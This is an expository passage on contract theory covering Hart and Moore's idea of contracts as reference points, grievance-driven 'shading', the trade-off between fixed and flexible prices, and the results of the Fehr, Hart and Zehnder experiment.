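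These designs can fail when an investment benefits the other party. Goeller and Stremitzer contrast such "cooperative" investments with the "selfish" ones in the papers on default terms. Suppose Ann's $30 tool makes each unit worth $10 more to Ben instead of cutting her costs. Without a contract, she gets half of the average $40 gain. Under the contract for four units, which gave her the right incentive to cut costs, Ben would get the improvement on those units even if the talks failed. On average she therefore gets nothing for it and has no incentive to improve quality.

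### When a party feels cheated

So far, the parties have always carried out the deal they reached. Hart and Moore point out that a court can enforce the letter of a contract but not its spirit. A judge can tell whether a caterer served food at a wedding, but not whether the cake was good or the hosts were friendly to the staff. In their theory, each party feels entitled to the best outcome the contract allows. A party that gets less feels aggrieved and withholds effort or cooperation, which Hart and Moore call shading. Its shading harms the other party by a fixed amount for every dollar it feels deprived of.

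In Hart and Moore's example, a good is worth $100 to the buyer and costs the seller nothing. Suppose Ann sells it to Ben without having agreed on a price beforehand, and each does the other 20 cents of harm for every dollar they feel deprived of. Both feel entitled to the whole $100. If they settle on $50, each feels deprived of $50 and does $10 of harm, so each ends up with $40. Another price wouldn't reduce the total harm, because it would make one feel less deprived and the other more deprived by the same amount. If they had fixed the price earlier, when both could still have dealt with other people, they would have had nothing to argue about. Hart and Moore think the market would then have made the price seem reasonable to both.

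A contract that leaves the price open can reward a party for reacting strongly to a grievance. Suppose Ann's work is worth $100 to Ben, who may choose any price from $20 to $80, and only Ann can withhold effort. Her grievance is the difference between $80 and the price he pays. If she does 50 cents of harm per dollar of grievance, he does best to pay $20, which leaves him with $50 after $30 of harm. If she does $1.20 of harm per dollar, paying $20 leaves him with only $8, while paying $80 leaves him with $20. Ann gains $60 from the stronger reaction, as long as Ben knows about it. Hart and Moore rule out harm of more than a dollar per dollar of grievance, so this doesn't happen in their model. Fixing the price at $50 would remove the reward, because the contract would allow no higher price for Ann to feel entitled to.

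The drawback of a fixed price is that it can prevent trade. In another of Hart and Moore's examples, three situations are possible.

| | Value to the buyer | Cost to the seller |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 0 |
| Second | 20 | 10 |
| Third | 20 | 0 |

A fixed price of 9 prevents trade in the second situation, and a fixed price of 10 prevents it in the first. A range from 9 to 10 allows trade in all three, but the parties will argue over the price in the third. If the situations are equally likely and harm is again 20 cents per dollar, the average gain is 12.93 with the range, 9.67 with a fixed price of 9, and 10 with a fixed price of 10.

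Hart and Moore conclude that parties should fix the things they disagree about most, such as price, and leave open the things where less is at stake. For example, employment contracts often fix the wage and let the employer choose the tasks. Hart and Moore doubt that parties can fix a price and renegotiate it only when necessary, because each party would start to feel entitled to a change whenever it suited them. Courts are also suspicious of renegotiated prices and often look for an objective reason for the change, such as an extra service.

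### Testing the theory

Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points—Experimental Evidence*, tested these ideas with students who traded as buyers and sellers for 15 rounds. A good was worth 140 points to the buyer if the seller delivered normal quality and 100 if the quality was low. Normal quality cost the seller 20 points in four out of five cases and 80 in the rest. Low quality cost 5 points more than normal quality, so a seller who cared only about profit would never choose it.

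Buyers chose between a rigid contract with a fixed price and a flexible one that let them set the price later, up to 140. Sellers then competed for the contract in an auction, which determined the price in a rigid contract or the lowest price the buyer could set in a flexible one. Rigid contracts never led to trade when the cost was 80, because the fixed price was too low.

| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
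|---|---|---|
| Average price when costs were low | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Normal quality when costs were low | 94% | 75% |
| Buyer's average profit | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Seller's average profit | 18.1 | 27.2 |

Buyers earned more with rigid contracts than with flexible ones, although they would have earned 86 points with rigid contracts and 93 with flexible ones if everyone had cared only about profit. Sellers delivered better quality under rigid contracts even though they earned less, which is hard to explain if they only disliked unequal profits. Buyer and seller together earned almost exactly the same under both contracts, about 96 points. Flexible contracts allowed more trade, which made up for the lower quality, but they shifted about 9 points from the buyer to the seller.

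When Fehr and colleagues lowered the highest possible price from 140 to 95, sellers with high costs delivered normal quality 95% of the time instead of 70%. They were paid slightly less, but they could no longer hope for more. In another version, a random device replaced the auction and set the terms based on prices from the earlier auctions. Sellers with rigid contracts then delivered normal quality 84% of the time instead of 94%, so a fixed price seems to prevent grievances better when sellers have competed over it.

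Sellers' grievances affected what buyers paid. When costs were low, buyers with flexible contracts could have paid about 40 on average, but sellers often responded to such prices with low quality. Buyers earned about the same on average at any price between 35 and 54, because better quality made up for the higher price.

An individual seller still had nothing to gain from taking offence. The experiment was anonymous and reshuffled the groups every round, so buyers couldn't know which sellers would punish a low price. A seller who punished one also lost 5 points. The benefit went to sellers in general, including the 27 out of 68 who never delivered low quality.
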